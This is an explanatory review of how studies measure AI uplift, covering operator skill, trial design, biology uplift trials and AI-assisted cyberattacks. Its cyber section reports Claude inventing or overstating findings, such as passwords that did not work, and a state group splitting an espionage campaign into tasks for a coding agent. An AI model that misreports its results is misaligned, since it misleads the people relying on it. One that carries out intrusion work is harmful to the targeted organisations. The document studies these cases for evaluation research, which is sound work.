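The link with perspective-taking comes from what participants wrote to the model. Some told it that they were beginners in physics or asked whether it could be wrong, while others typed a few keywords. The same person also got better replies on questions where they did more perspective-taking. Fixed traits such as education can't explain that difference, but people may write more carefully about questions they half understand. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that people who scored zero for perspective-taking got no benefit from AI.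 The estimate is −0.07, but its 95% interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a sizeable benefit is possible.

The same paper tests whether κ measures only willingness to copy the model's answers by looking at questions the AI could not solve by itself. Users still improved on these by 0.80, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01. If that figure is in log-odds, as is usual in statistical models of this kind, their odds of success more than doubled. People who improved more on questions the AI could solve also tended to improve more on those it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80.

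Copying can't easily explain this, but different prompts and second looks might explain some of it. The AI "could not solve" a question if it failed with the researchers' prompt, but a user who asked differently may have got the right answer from it. People also correct some mistakes just by looking at a question again. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having a control group answer every question twice without AI.

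Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data on AI models often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were built for. This matters less for estimating the abilities of 667 people than for ranking models. A more important limitation is that if each person works with only one AI model, we can't tell from the data whether some people work better with particular models. Someone's κ might reflect a general skill, or a skill specific to GPT-4o that would be useless with its successor.

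### Running old prompts on a new model

When a better model comes out, people usually change how they use it, so comparing results before and after mixes the effects of the two changes. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) separates these effects with an experiment in which people wrote prompts for an image generator to copy a target picture as closely as possible. The researchers randomly gave each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without saying which, and each person wrote at least ten prompts. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Those users had never seen the new model's output when they wrote their prompts, so any improvement must come from the model. The remaining gap between these images and the ones DALL-E 3 users got comes from differences in the prompts the two groups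 wrote.

A longer version of the paper adds an experiment in which people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family-owned brewery in Vermont. The two experiments had 3,750 participants and about 37,000 prompts.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,893 | 1,857 |
| Gain from the upgrade, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share from the model, with old prompts | 51% | 93% |
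| Share from changed prompts | 48% | 7% |

In both tasks, DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts about 24% longer, with the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably described more of the picture. Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters a great deal when the task has a fixed target and much less when it is open-ended.

That conclusion is reasonable for the shares but less certain for the amounts. Multiplying each share by the total gain suggests that changed prompts added about 0.09 standard deviations in the copying task and 0.04 in the logo task. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true amounts could be equal. The shares differ so much mainly because the new model itself helped far more with logos. The tasks were also scored differently. Software measured how closely each copy matched its target, while a language model chose the better logo in nearly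 21 million pairs. Human judges often disagreed about the logos, so it is hard to know whether the language model missed improvements that a client would have noticed.

The 48% is also only one possible split, because the model and the prompts interact and the result depends on which is changed first. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first. They also ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2 and found no detectable benefit, so the detailed prompts helped only with a model that could follow them. Changing the prompts first would therefore attribute nearly all of the improvement to the model.

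Jahani and colleagues include a formula, only as an illustration, that doesn't match what happened in their experiment. It sets the quality of the output at Q = 1 − e^(−csx), where c is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is effort. It assumes that users choose the effort that maximises Q − kx, where k is the penalty per unit of effort, so the best choice is x = ln(cs/k)/(cs). If k is 0.01 and a new model raises cs from 0.25 to 0.5, the best effort falls from about 13 units to 8. In the experiment, users wrote more with the better model. The formula also allows even a poor model to produce a near-perfect picture if the user tries hard enough, which DALL-E 2 could not do. The experimental results don't depend on the formula.

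A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt. In the copying task, the rewriting removed 58% of the new model's benefit, apparently because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target. In the logo task, it made no detectable difference. Anyone testing "DALL-E 3" on its default setting would have measured both models together, and might have attributed errors GPT-4 introduced to the users or the image generator.

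Rerunning old prompts requires no new participants, so researchers can easily estimate what an upgrade adds for existing users. This worked here because the image generators had no memory of earlier prompts. In a conversation, each user message after the first responds to the model's previous reply. A new model would reply differently, so the user's old messages might no longer make sense. For most work with chatbots, researchers have to test both models with real people.

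### Crossing people with models

A crossed design tests every kind of operator with every model. The table gives exact success rates for an invented task. The researchers measure people's skill with AI beforehand and randomly choose some of the unpractised people for training.

| Operator | No AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpractised | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Unpractised, then trained | 20% | 40% | 50% |
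| Skilled with AI | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| Nobody | – | 35% | 55% |

Comparing either model with no AI in the same row gives the uplift for that kind of operator. Model A adds 10 points for unpractised people and 30 for skilled ones. Comparing A with B in the same row shows how much better the newer model is when the operators stay the same. Model B adds a further 15 points for unpractised people but only 5 for skilled ones, who were already using most of A's capability.

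Comparing rows shows the value of skill. Skilled users score 20 points more than unpractised users with model A and 10 points more with model B. The no-AI column is needed to check whether skilled users are simply better at the task. If they had scored 35% without AI, 15 of the 20 points with model A could have come from that. Even with equal scores in that column, skilled users may differ from the rest in other ways, such as patience. The training comparison avoids this problem because the study assigned training at random, so training caused the 10-point improvement with model A and the 5-point improvement with model B.

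The bottom row shows whether the operator helps. Unpractised people using either model score lower than the model does alone, while skilled people improve on A's score by 15 points but don't improve on B's. Someone who tested only unpractised people with A would report an uplift of 10 points and might call the model weak, even though it scores 35% alone and 50% with skilled users.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that few studies include a model-alone arm, even though it needs no participants. The *ChatBench* dataset covers 396 benchmark questions and two language models, with answers from the models alone, from people alone, and from 7,336 conversations between people and models. The models' accuracy on their own did not predict how accurate people would be when using them.

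Researchers should measure skill with AI on different tasks from those in the main trial. Otherwise, the people labelled "skilled" will be those who did well with the model in the trial, some of them by luck. A single task is rarely enough. Suppose people's scores on any two tasks correlate at only 0.2. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of n such tasks has a reliability of 0.2n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)), where 1 is a perfect measure of lasting differences between people. One task gives 0.2, five give 0.56 and ten give 0.71. With a one-task measure, a real effect of skill would look much smaller than it is.

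Doing several tasks in the main trial also helps, particularly if each person uses both models. Researchers can then see whether the people who do best with A also do best with B, which would be good evidence of a general skill. They need to randomise the order, because people who start with A will have had some practice by the time they reach B. They can also hide which model is which, as Jahani and colleagues did. This can keep participants' enthusiasm and expectations from affecting the comparison between A and B, but not a comparison with the no-AI arm, because participants know whether they have a chatbot.

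### How many people this takes

The fourfold and sixteenfold sample sizes for comparing beginners with experts also apply to comparing skilled with unskilled users of AI. The study estimates each group's uplift from only half the participants, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors.

The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found an average gain from AI of 0.53 standard deviations. The table shows how many people a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and for detecting differences between operators. The last column uses the stricter standard of evidence that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims.

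| What the trial should detect | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Average uplift of 0.53 | 110 | 190 |
| Interaction of 0.53 | 450 | 760 |
| Interaction of 0.27 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. The median study had 110 participants, just enough to detect a typical average effect. A trial of that size has about a 28% chance of detecting an interaction as large as that effect and an 11% chance of detecting one half as large.

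Small trials also exaggerate the interactions they find. With 110 people, an interaction has to be estimated at about 0.75 or more to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.27, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about 2.8 times the true value. So if one small trial finds that experts gain far more than novices and another finds no difference, the results may both be consistent with the same true effect.

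Uneven groups increase the required sample size further. If only one participant in ten is skilled, the trial needs 2.8 times as many people as a balanced one to estimate the interaction equally well. Researchers studying skill should therefore screen a large pool and invite roughly equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people, even if skilled people are rare in the population.

Giving each person more tasks reduces the noise in that person's score and often costs less than recruiting someone new. In its first trial, METR learned a fair amount about 16 programmers from 246 tasks. But more tasks can't show whether those 16 resemble other programmers, and comparing kinds of people still requires plenty of people of each kind. Company roll-outs are another source of large samples. One of the practitioners pointed out that firms often introduce AI tools in stages anyway, so researchers could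 compare staff who already have a tool with staff still waiting for it.

### What goes wrong in practice

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025. They approached 53 people, and 16 agreed. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the results mostly reflect experience at universities and research institutes. Six of the studies they discussed were about biology, and 15 were randomized trials. Only three had more than 1,000 participants.

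Several practitioners worried about differences in AI literacy, the study's term for skill at using AI. One said that a complete newcomer would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning. Paskov and colleagues warn that uneven skill can also bias a comparison if one arm happens to get more of the skilled users, which is most likely in a small trial. The practitioners' remedies include measuring skill at recruitment, balancing it across the arms, giving everyone introductory training, and adjusting for skill in the analysis.

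The model can also change during a trial. One practitioner planned a cybersecurity experiment around models that could run code and install software, then found that they refused far more often after an update. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms is still fair, but the result describes a changing product instead of a particular model. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm get different treatments. In a crossed design, the effect of an unnoticed update to model A could easily be mistaken for a difference between A and B, or for participants getting better with practice. To prevent these problems, researchers need developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of the study. Jahani and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem because they ran the old prompts several weeks after the copying experiment. They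 regenerated all the original images at the same time, so that any change in the models affected both sides of the comparison.

People in the control arm may use AI when they are not supposed to. A practitioner contrasted this with drug trials, in which people who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere. Cheating shrinks the measured uplift and can also distort the comparison between skilled and unskilled users. Suppose a model adds 30 points for skilled users and 10 for unskilled ones. If half of the skilled people in the control arm secretly use it and none of the unskilled people do, the measured uplifts will be 15 and 10, and the gap between the groups will fall from 20 points to 5. This pattern is likely, because skilled users have the strongest habit of using AI and know where to find a model.

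To prevent cheating, the practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two arms, and rewards for following the rules. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to using AI and still be paid. The amnesty is a good idea, but some would then remove the cheaters from the data. This is risky because it takes keen AI users out of the control arm and leaves similar people in the treatment arm, so the two are no longer comparable. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis, state how many cheated, and separately report the result without the cheaters.

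### What to record

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four concern whether a trial measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support it, and the fifth is transparency. The paper criticizes uplift studies for often omitting the model's version, its prompts and settings, the interface design, how the researchers checked that participants followed the rules, and any departures from the original plan. It recommends that researchers define the population by both subject knowledge and experience with AI, and plan for enough participants if they want to study interactions.

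According to the guidelines, the STREAM reporting standard covers benchmark evaluations and explicitly excludes randomized trials with people. A crossed study would therefore need STREAM, or something like it, for the model-alone arm and the trial guidelines for the rest. The study should report both arms in enough detail to compare them, including who wrote the prompt for the model-alone test and how many attempts it took.

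Full transcripts are also worth keeping, because they let researchers see whether people asked poor questions or ignored good answers, and run at least the opening prompts on later models. But adjusting for prompt quality when comparing two models would be a mistake. In the picture-copying task, the better model led people to write better prompts, so this adjustment would have removed about half of the upgrade's benefit from the estimate. Researchers can safely adjust for skill measured before the trial, because the assigned model cannot have affected it.

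### Whether to train the participants

Random assignment makes the comparison between arms fair even if participants differ in skill and no one is trained. Giving everyone the same course mainly changes whose uplift the trial measures, from people as they are now to people who have taken that course. A hospital that plans to train its staff before buying a model would want the uplift for trained people, but an agency that wants to know what will happen in the month after a public release would want it for people as they are now.

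Training doesn't necessarily make people equally skilled either. Some will learn more than others, so differences in skill could even grow. Training may not help at all, as with the consultants whose short introduction to prompting seemed to make their recommendations worse. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) gives a possible reason. It reanalyses the experiments in an earlier meta-analysis according to whether participants found out if their answers were right. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat more synergy. When the AI explained its advice, human–AI pairs did better than the better of the two alone if people also got feedback, and worse if they didn't. Other differences between the experiments could explain these results, but an effect of feedback would make sense because people can't learn when to trust a model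 without finding out when it was wrong.

This suggests that the training arm's course should be mostly practice on tasks with known answers. The tasks should differ from those in the trial, or the course will teach the subject as well as the tool. Some people in the no-AI arm should also take the course, to check that it doesn't raise unaided scores. Participants should practice on the model under test, or on several models, since habits learned on one may not work on another.

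The best design is to randomize who gets trained, because researchers can then use one trial to measure both the model's effect and the effect of skill at using it. This also takes fewer participants than studying skill that people already have. If the training has no effect on unaided work, its effect on uplift is the difference in performance between trained and untrained people who have the model, so researchers don't need to subtract one uplift from another. Detecting a training effect of 0.53 standard deviations takes about 110 people with the model, while detecting an interaction of the same size takes 450 participants.

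The remaining difficulty is deciding how much training is enough. Testing people after two, ten and forty hours of practice would show whether their scores had levelled off. If scores were still rising at forty hours, the trial would have measured how much the model helps people with that much practice, but not what more experienced users could do with it.

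## What have biology trials found about novices, experts and models alone?

Researchers have tested beginners, trained scientists and models alone on biology tasks, but rarely all three on the same task. The trials also differ in their models, time limits and scoring methods, so a difference between two studies' results may have little to do with who was using the model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

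Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of beginners doing physical laboratory work. All 153 participants took a four-hour course in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that usually block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques.

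Participants got a stocked laboratory, a list of goals and 156 hours, but no instructions. Three core tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus and used one that cannot replicate by itself. The main outcome was success at all three, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
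| Core: growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Core: producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the main outcome, but only five people succeeded without models and four with them. Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants can change such a result. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

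The researchers therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They chose this analysis after the trial, but it uses far more information than an analysis based on nine successes.

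The interval makes a very large effect unlikely, but it includes the effect that experts expected. They predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. They were more clearly wrong about how often beginners would succeed at all.

Models seem to have helped people get further. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, or 16 of 17 by the count in Active Site's summary. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

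Assembling DNA went less well. People who used the models made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show someone doing a technique properly.

### Did experience change the benefit?

Hong and colleagues also looked for moderators, characteristics of people that change how much the model helps them. They detected no effect of biology experience, experience with language models or nonverbal reasoning, which is weak evidence that these characteristics don't matter.

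The main outcome had only nine successes, too few to compare more and less experienced people. The researchers therefore used only the cell-growing task, where 95 people succeeded, to test whether experience changed the benefit from models. If half the participants counted as experienced, the two halves' gains on that task would have had to differ by about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. The average gain was 13.5 points, so models could have added 27 points for one half and nothing for the other, and the trial would more likely than not have missed the difference.

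The participants were also too similar. The researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave everyone the same AI course. Lewontin's warning about studies that cover a narrow range applies here, since we can't learn much about the effect of ten years in a laboratory by comparing a complete beginner with someone who has spent ten days in one.

People who used the models more did not do detectably better at growing cells. But people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from using the models.

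There is some evidence that differences between participants mattered. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled DNA had completed the core sequence. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about four people would have managed both, but nine did. Some participants were evidently better at laboratory work in general, or more persistent. Attendance explains part of the pattern, because 25 people left early or missed too many sessions.

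### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day research task, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five with only the internet.

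Three people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A final test confirmed that three people with the model and two without it had made the intended product.

Staff offered help to participants who were stuck, sometimes with writing another prompt. This let the researchers observe more of the task, but it also gave participants knowledge and collaborative skill that someone working alone would not have had.

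Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use a model, because people and circumstances vary too much for significance tests to be useful. Their own observations support the value of description. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no such button, which a count of successes would not have revealed. But descriptions can't show how often a model turns failure into success. To measure that, researchers still need a control arm and enough people.

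### Novices at a computer

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found much more uplift on tasks that people could do at a computer. It tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of questions and coding problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, so novices with models were right between three and four times as often but were still wrong on most questions. The headline figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds rather than accuracy rates.

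Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 with the internet and 0.277 with models, while experts scored 0.222. The exception was a test of molecular biology methods, on which novices with models scored 0.253, experts scored 0.325, and a model alone scored 0.492.

Much of this evidence comes from very few people. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through all six sets of short questions, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person's results with and without models removes differences in ability between people, but the order was fixed rather than random. The participants also picked their tasks from a shared list, so harder questions could have ended up more often on one side. What they learned from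 a model could have helped them later when they worked without one, which would make the uplift look smaller. Another ten people might also use the models quite differently, and asking the same ten more questions would not reveal this.

The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each to work with or without models, usually on one long task, with about 15 people per task. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero.

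These participants described themselves as novices in biology, though one's notes mention drawing on past laboratory work. Some had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and the group included expert red-teamers. The participants may therefore have been better at using models than Active Site's students were after a four-hour course, which could explain some of the difference between the two studies. The tasks probably explain more of it, since these participants didn't have to do anything by hand.

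### Unequal baselines

The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question on the virology test, while experts had 15 to 30. Both novice groups had the same limit, so extra time can't explain why novices did better with models than without them. But experts might have closed some of the gap with an extra hour. A fair test of whether a model can replace expertise would also include experts with access to the model, and this study had none.

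The models working alone often did better than the novices who used models, even though the models alone were also at a disadvantage. On the short questions, each model got a plain prompt with no worked examples, while novices could question several models for an hour and compare their answers.

Whether novices made the answers worse depends on which model they are compared with. A novice who picked a model at random and copied its answer would expect to get the average model's score. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.413 and the average model scored 0.411, so novices made no detectable difference relative to the average model. To match the best model, they would have had to know which one it was. Part of their shortfall from the best model therefore comes from not choosing it, and telling them which model to use could fix that part.

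Novices scored 0.278 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while the best model scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working with a model is especially valuable on less structured problems. But there were only 18 questions, so the novices' score corresponds to five correct answers, and with two fewer they would have scored below the model. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found some of its questions online.

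A long virology design task shows how much a baseline can depend on how the test is set up. There was no clear difference between novices without models, who scored 0.582, and those with models, who scored 0.534. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the models had less to add. The models working alone did not get the paper. Two of them refused most of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero, which lowered the models' average for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. The instructions for human participants also left out a section worth three of the ten grading criteria, so the researchers graded people on the other seven.

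### When deferring helps

Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better. This is expected when the model knows much more than the person, because overriding it then spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones. But the finding is only an association, and people may have deferred more on questions where the models agreed with each other, which were probably easier.

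About 83% of participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe. Checking only helps if the person can tell which answer is right. When novices said they were 100% confident, those with models scored about 0.45 on average and those without scored about 0.35.

The researchers also suggest that correcting major errors explains more of the improvement than gathering information or getting explanations. Using a statistical model, they estimate that access to AI made such corrections 37 percentage points more common, with an interval from 6 to 67. That is hard to reconcile with the raw figures, in which only 17% of participants with models and 10% of those without recorded any such correction. The estimate also compares people with and without models, so it doesn't show that the users who corrected the most errors scored best.

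The users who benefited from deferring to a model were different from those who knew how to challenge Claude Mythos 5.1 and caught more of its errors, so the two findings need not conflict. A novice who overrules a model on a virology question is probably wrong, but a specialist who does so may have noticed a real problem. Anthropic reports that in the crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5.1, specialists in plant disease spotted a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

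### Trials with trained biologists

OpenAI published one of the first trials with trained scientists in January 2024. Fifty biology experts and fifty students answered written questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and the internet and the rest with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher than students without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

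Experts appeared to gain more, but a trial of 100 people is far too small to establish this. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The study's design is still valuable because it gave the same tasks to two kinds of operator, with a control group for each.

Few developers followed this example at first. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It lists none for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was 18 months old by then.

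Anthropic has since run several trials with more qualified people. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes one in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a known virus. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
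|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six colleagues who had only the internet. Every protocol had at least one critical failure, and the average number of critical failures was well above 1.8. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

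With ten biologists per group, the results for the two Opus models are noisy. The group with the newer model did worse, but the groups contained different people, and those with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

A typical biologist added no detectable benefit to Mythos Preview on this task. The model's five attempts alone ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols that people wrote with its help. The best biologist's protocol had two critical failures, fewer than the three to five in the model's own attempts. That may reflect skill, but the best of 12 protocols will usually beat the best of five even if both groups are equally good on average. The model also had more tools when working alone, so the comparison is partly between two setups of the model.

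The same card describes ten other PhD biologists who used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. None produced a plan that graders judged both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. The graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Experts in virology and weapons defence consistently reached largely feasible scenarios with the same model. Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but the two groups were also scored differently. The experts rated the feasibility of their own scenarios, while independent graders assessed the biologists' plans.

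Several of these experts felt that the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that the others may have been worse at recognising the model's errors outside their own fields. In tests of the later Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic says the model provided more on scientific tasks in chemistry when users had more expertise and put more work into elicitation. Both could be true if beginners learn the most from a model but experts still get the best work out of it. A survey that asks only how helpful the model felt would not distinguish between these two effects.

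### Specialists, generalists and AI experts

Anthropic ran its crop-protection exercise, which paired biologists with AI experts, with Mythos 5 in June 2026 and with Mythos 5.1 in September. In June, two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist, but in September the specialists were slightly ahead.

Neither run shows much about specialists. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two of six places one time in five. In September, the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the runs suggest that any advantage specialists had over other biologists with PhDs was small in this exercise.

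Every team had the model, so the estimates of uplift come from people imagining how the work would have gone without it. In June, graders estimated that the plans, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic reports that in September, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

These impressions could be right, but two trials give reason for caution. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped, while people with models became less convinced that they did. Even two or three teams working without the model would have provided some check on the graders' estimates.

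MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons depends mostly on what the model failed to do when experts and non-experts tested it. If the testers had been better at using the model, it might have failed less often. Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the September results do not cover its latest one.

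### Which comparisons are missing

| Study | Operators | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written questions on threats | Internet only | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three days in a laboratory | Internet only | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
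| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices with brief AI training | Eight weeks in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, some experienced with AI | Questions and coding | Internet only, experts, models alone | About 17% correct, against 5%; often below the models |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with PhDs | Written protocol | Internet only, model alone | 4.3 critical failures, against 4.0 for the model alone |
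| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 6 pairs of biologist and AI expert | Research plan | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Generalists took the top two places |

On written tasks, the operators in these studies rarely did better than a good model alone. Novices often did worse than the model, and biologists with PhDs roughly matched it. It is plausible that people contribute more as their expertise grows, and that real specialists would improve on the model, but no single study has tested this. The novices and the biologists had different models and different tasks, and the biologists had a much longer piece of work to improve.

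In the laboratory, people also had to do the work by hand, which no written test measures. Active Site's results could mean that this manual work was the main obstacle for its participants, that the participants asked poor questions, or that the mid-2025 models gave poor answers about DNA. Hong and colleagues say that separating such explanations is a key challenge for future trials.

No published trial seems to have compared experts with and without a model in a physical laboratory, or tested biology novices there who are highly skilled with AI. Testing such novices would help show whether laboratory skill or prompting limited Active Site's participants. On written tasks, the most obvious missing trial would give novices and experts the same current model, questions and time, and also score the model alone. None of these studies randomly assigned AI training, so they can't show how much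 more a model would help people if they were better at using it.

Active Site mentions PhD students as a group it could study next. Adding them to the same trial might not reveal much, because trained biologists could probably complete most of its tasks without a model. Almost no beginner would finish a task hard enough to leave experts room for improvement. To compare the two groups, researchers will therefore need to record how far each person gets and how long each step takes, as well as who finishes.

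## How much of an AI-assisted cyberattack is the operator's work?

Biology trials have to use harmless stand-ins for an attack. In cybersecurity, investigators can also study real attacks in which people used AI. Records of these attacks can show what the attackers and the model each did, but because there is no control arm, they can't show what the same attackers would have achieved without the model.

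### What "80 to 90%" counts

In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using software tools and choosing each step based on the results of the last. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" by itself, and people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort.

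Anthropic estimated these figures from the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity. It doesn't define a unit of tactical work, though the figures depend heavily on which unit is used. The first two rows of the table are Anthropic's own examples of stages in the attack.

| What is counted | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
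| Time spent extracting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |
| Decisions at critical points, per campaign | 0 | Perhaps 4–6 |

People did between 1% and 14% of the work in these examples when measured by time and far less than 1% when measured by requests, because Claude made thousands of requests, but people made all of the critical decisions.

Counting only tactical work also leaves out some of the hardest human work. Before the attacks began, people built the software framework that divided each operation into tasks and passed them to Claude. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this framework the hardest part of the system. Anthropic nevertheless describes the 80 to 90% figure as a share of the whole campaign in its shorter summary of the case.

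Some of Claude's work was also worthless. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. A count of actions includes these mistakes in Claude's share of the work, even though they made more work for the people checking its results.

### Why a share of actions is not uplift

The share of actions performed by software shows how the work was divided, not how much the software improved the result. Suppose a security tester types one command and an ordinary scanning program checks 10,000 addresses. If the tester then gives the same job to an AI agent, the agent will perform over 99% of the actions, but its uplift over the scanning program may be zero. A model that does only 1% of the work can also be the reason an attack succeeds, if it answers the one question on which the operator was stuck.

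The percentage also doesn't measure how much the operator or Claude contributed to the outcome. The espionage campaign would have stopped if nobody had approved the next stage, however much work Claude had already done.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, similarly wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could use, and said the techniques were all familiar. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared such evidence privately with its partners, which answers part of Beaumont's complaint but not Easterly's question about what AI contributed.

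Klein also estimated that the operation would have taken about ten people without AI. This is closer to a measure of uplift than the 80 to 90% figure, because it compares the operation with one done without AI. But it is an informal estimate from the company that makes the model, and it covers only the labour saved, not whether ten people would have broken into more or fewer organisations.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. The attackers' skill in building their framework might explain some of the difference between their results and other people's. His doubt is also harder to sustain now that investigators have found many other attackers using agents in 2026.

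### An intruder who could not improvise

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a very different operator. A Russian-speaking person or small group, apparently motivated by money, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. They got in through weak passwords and used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools.

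The researchers judged the intruder's own technical skill to be low to medium, for several reasons:

- The intruder could run standard tools but couldn't work out why an attempt had failed, or adapt when a network differed from the model's plan.
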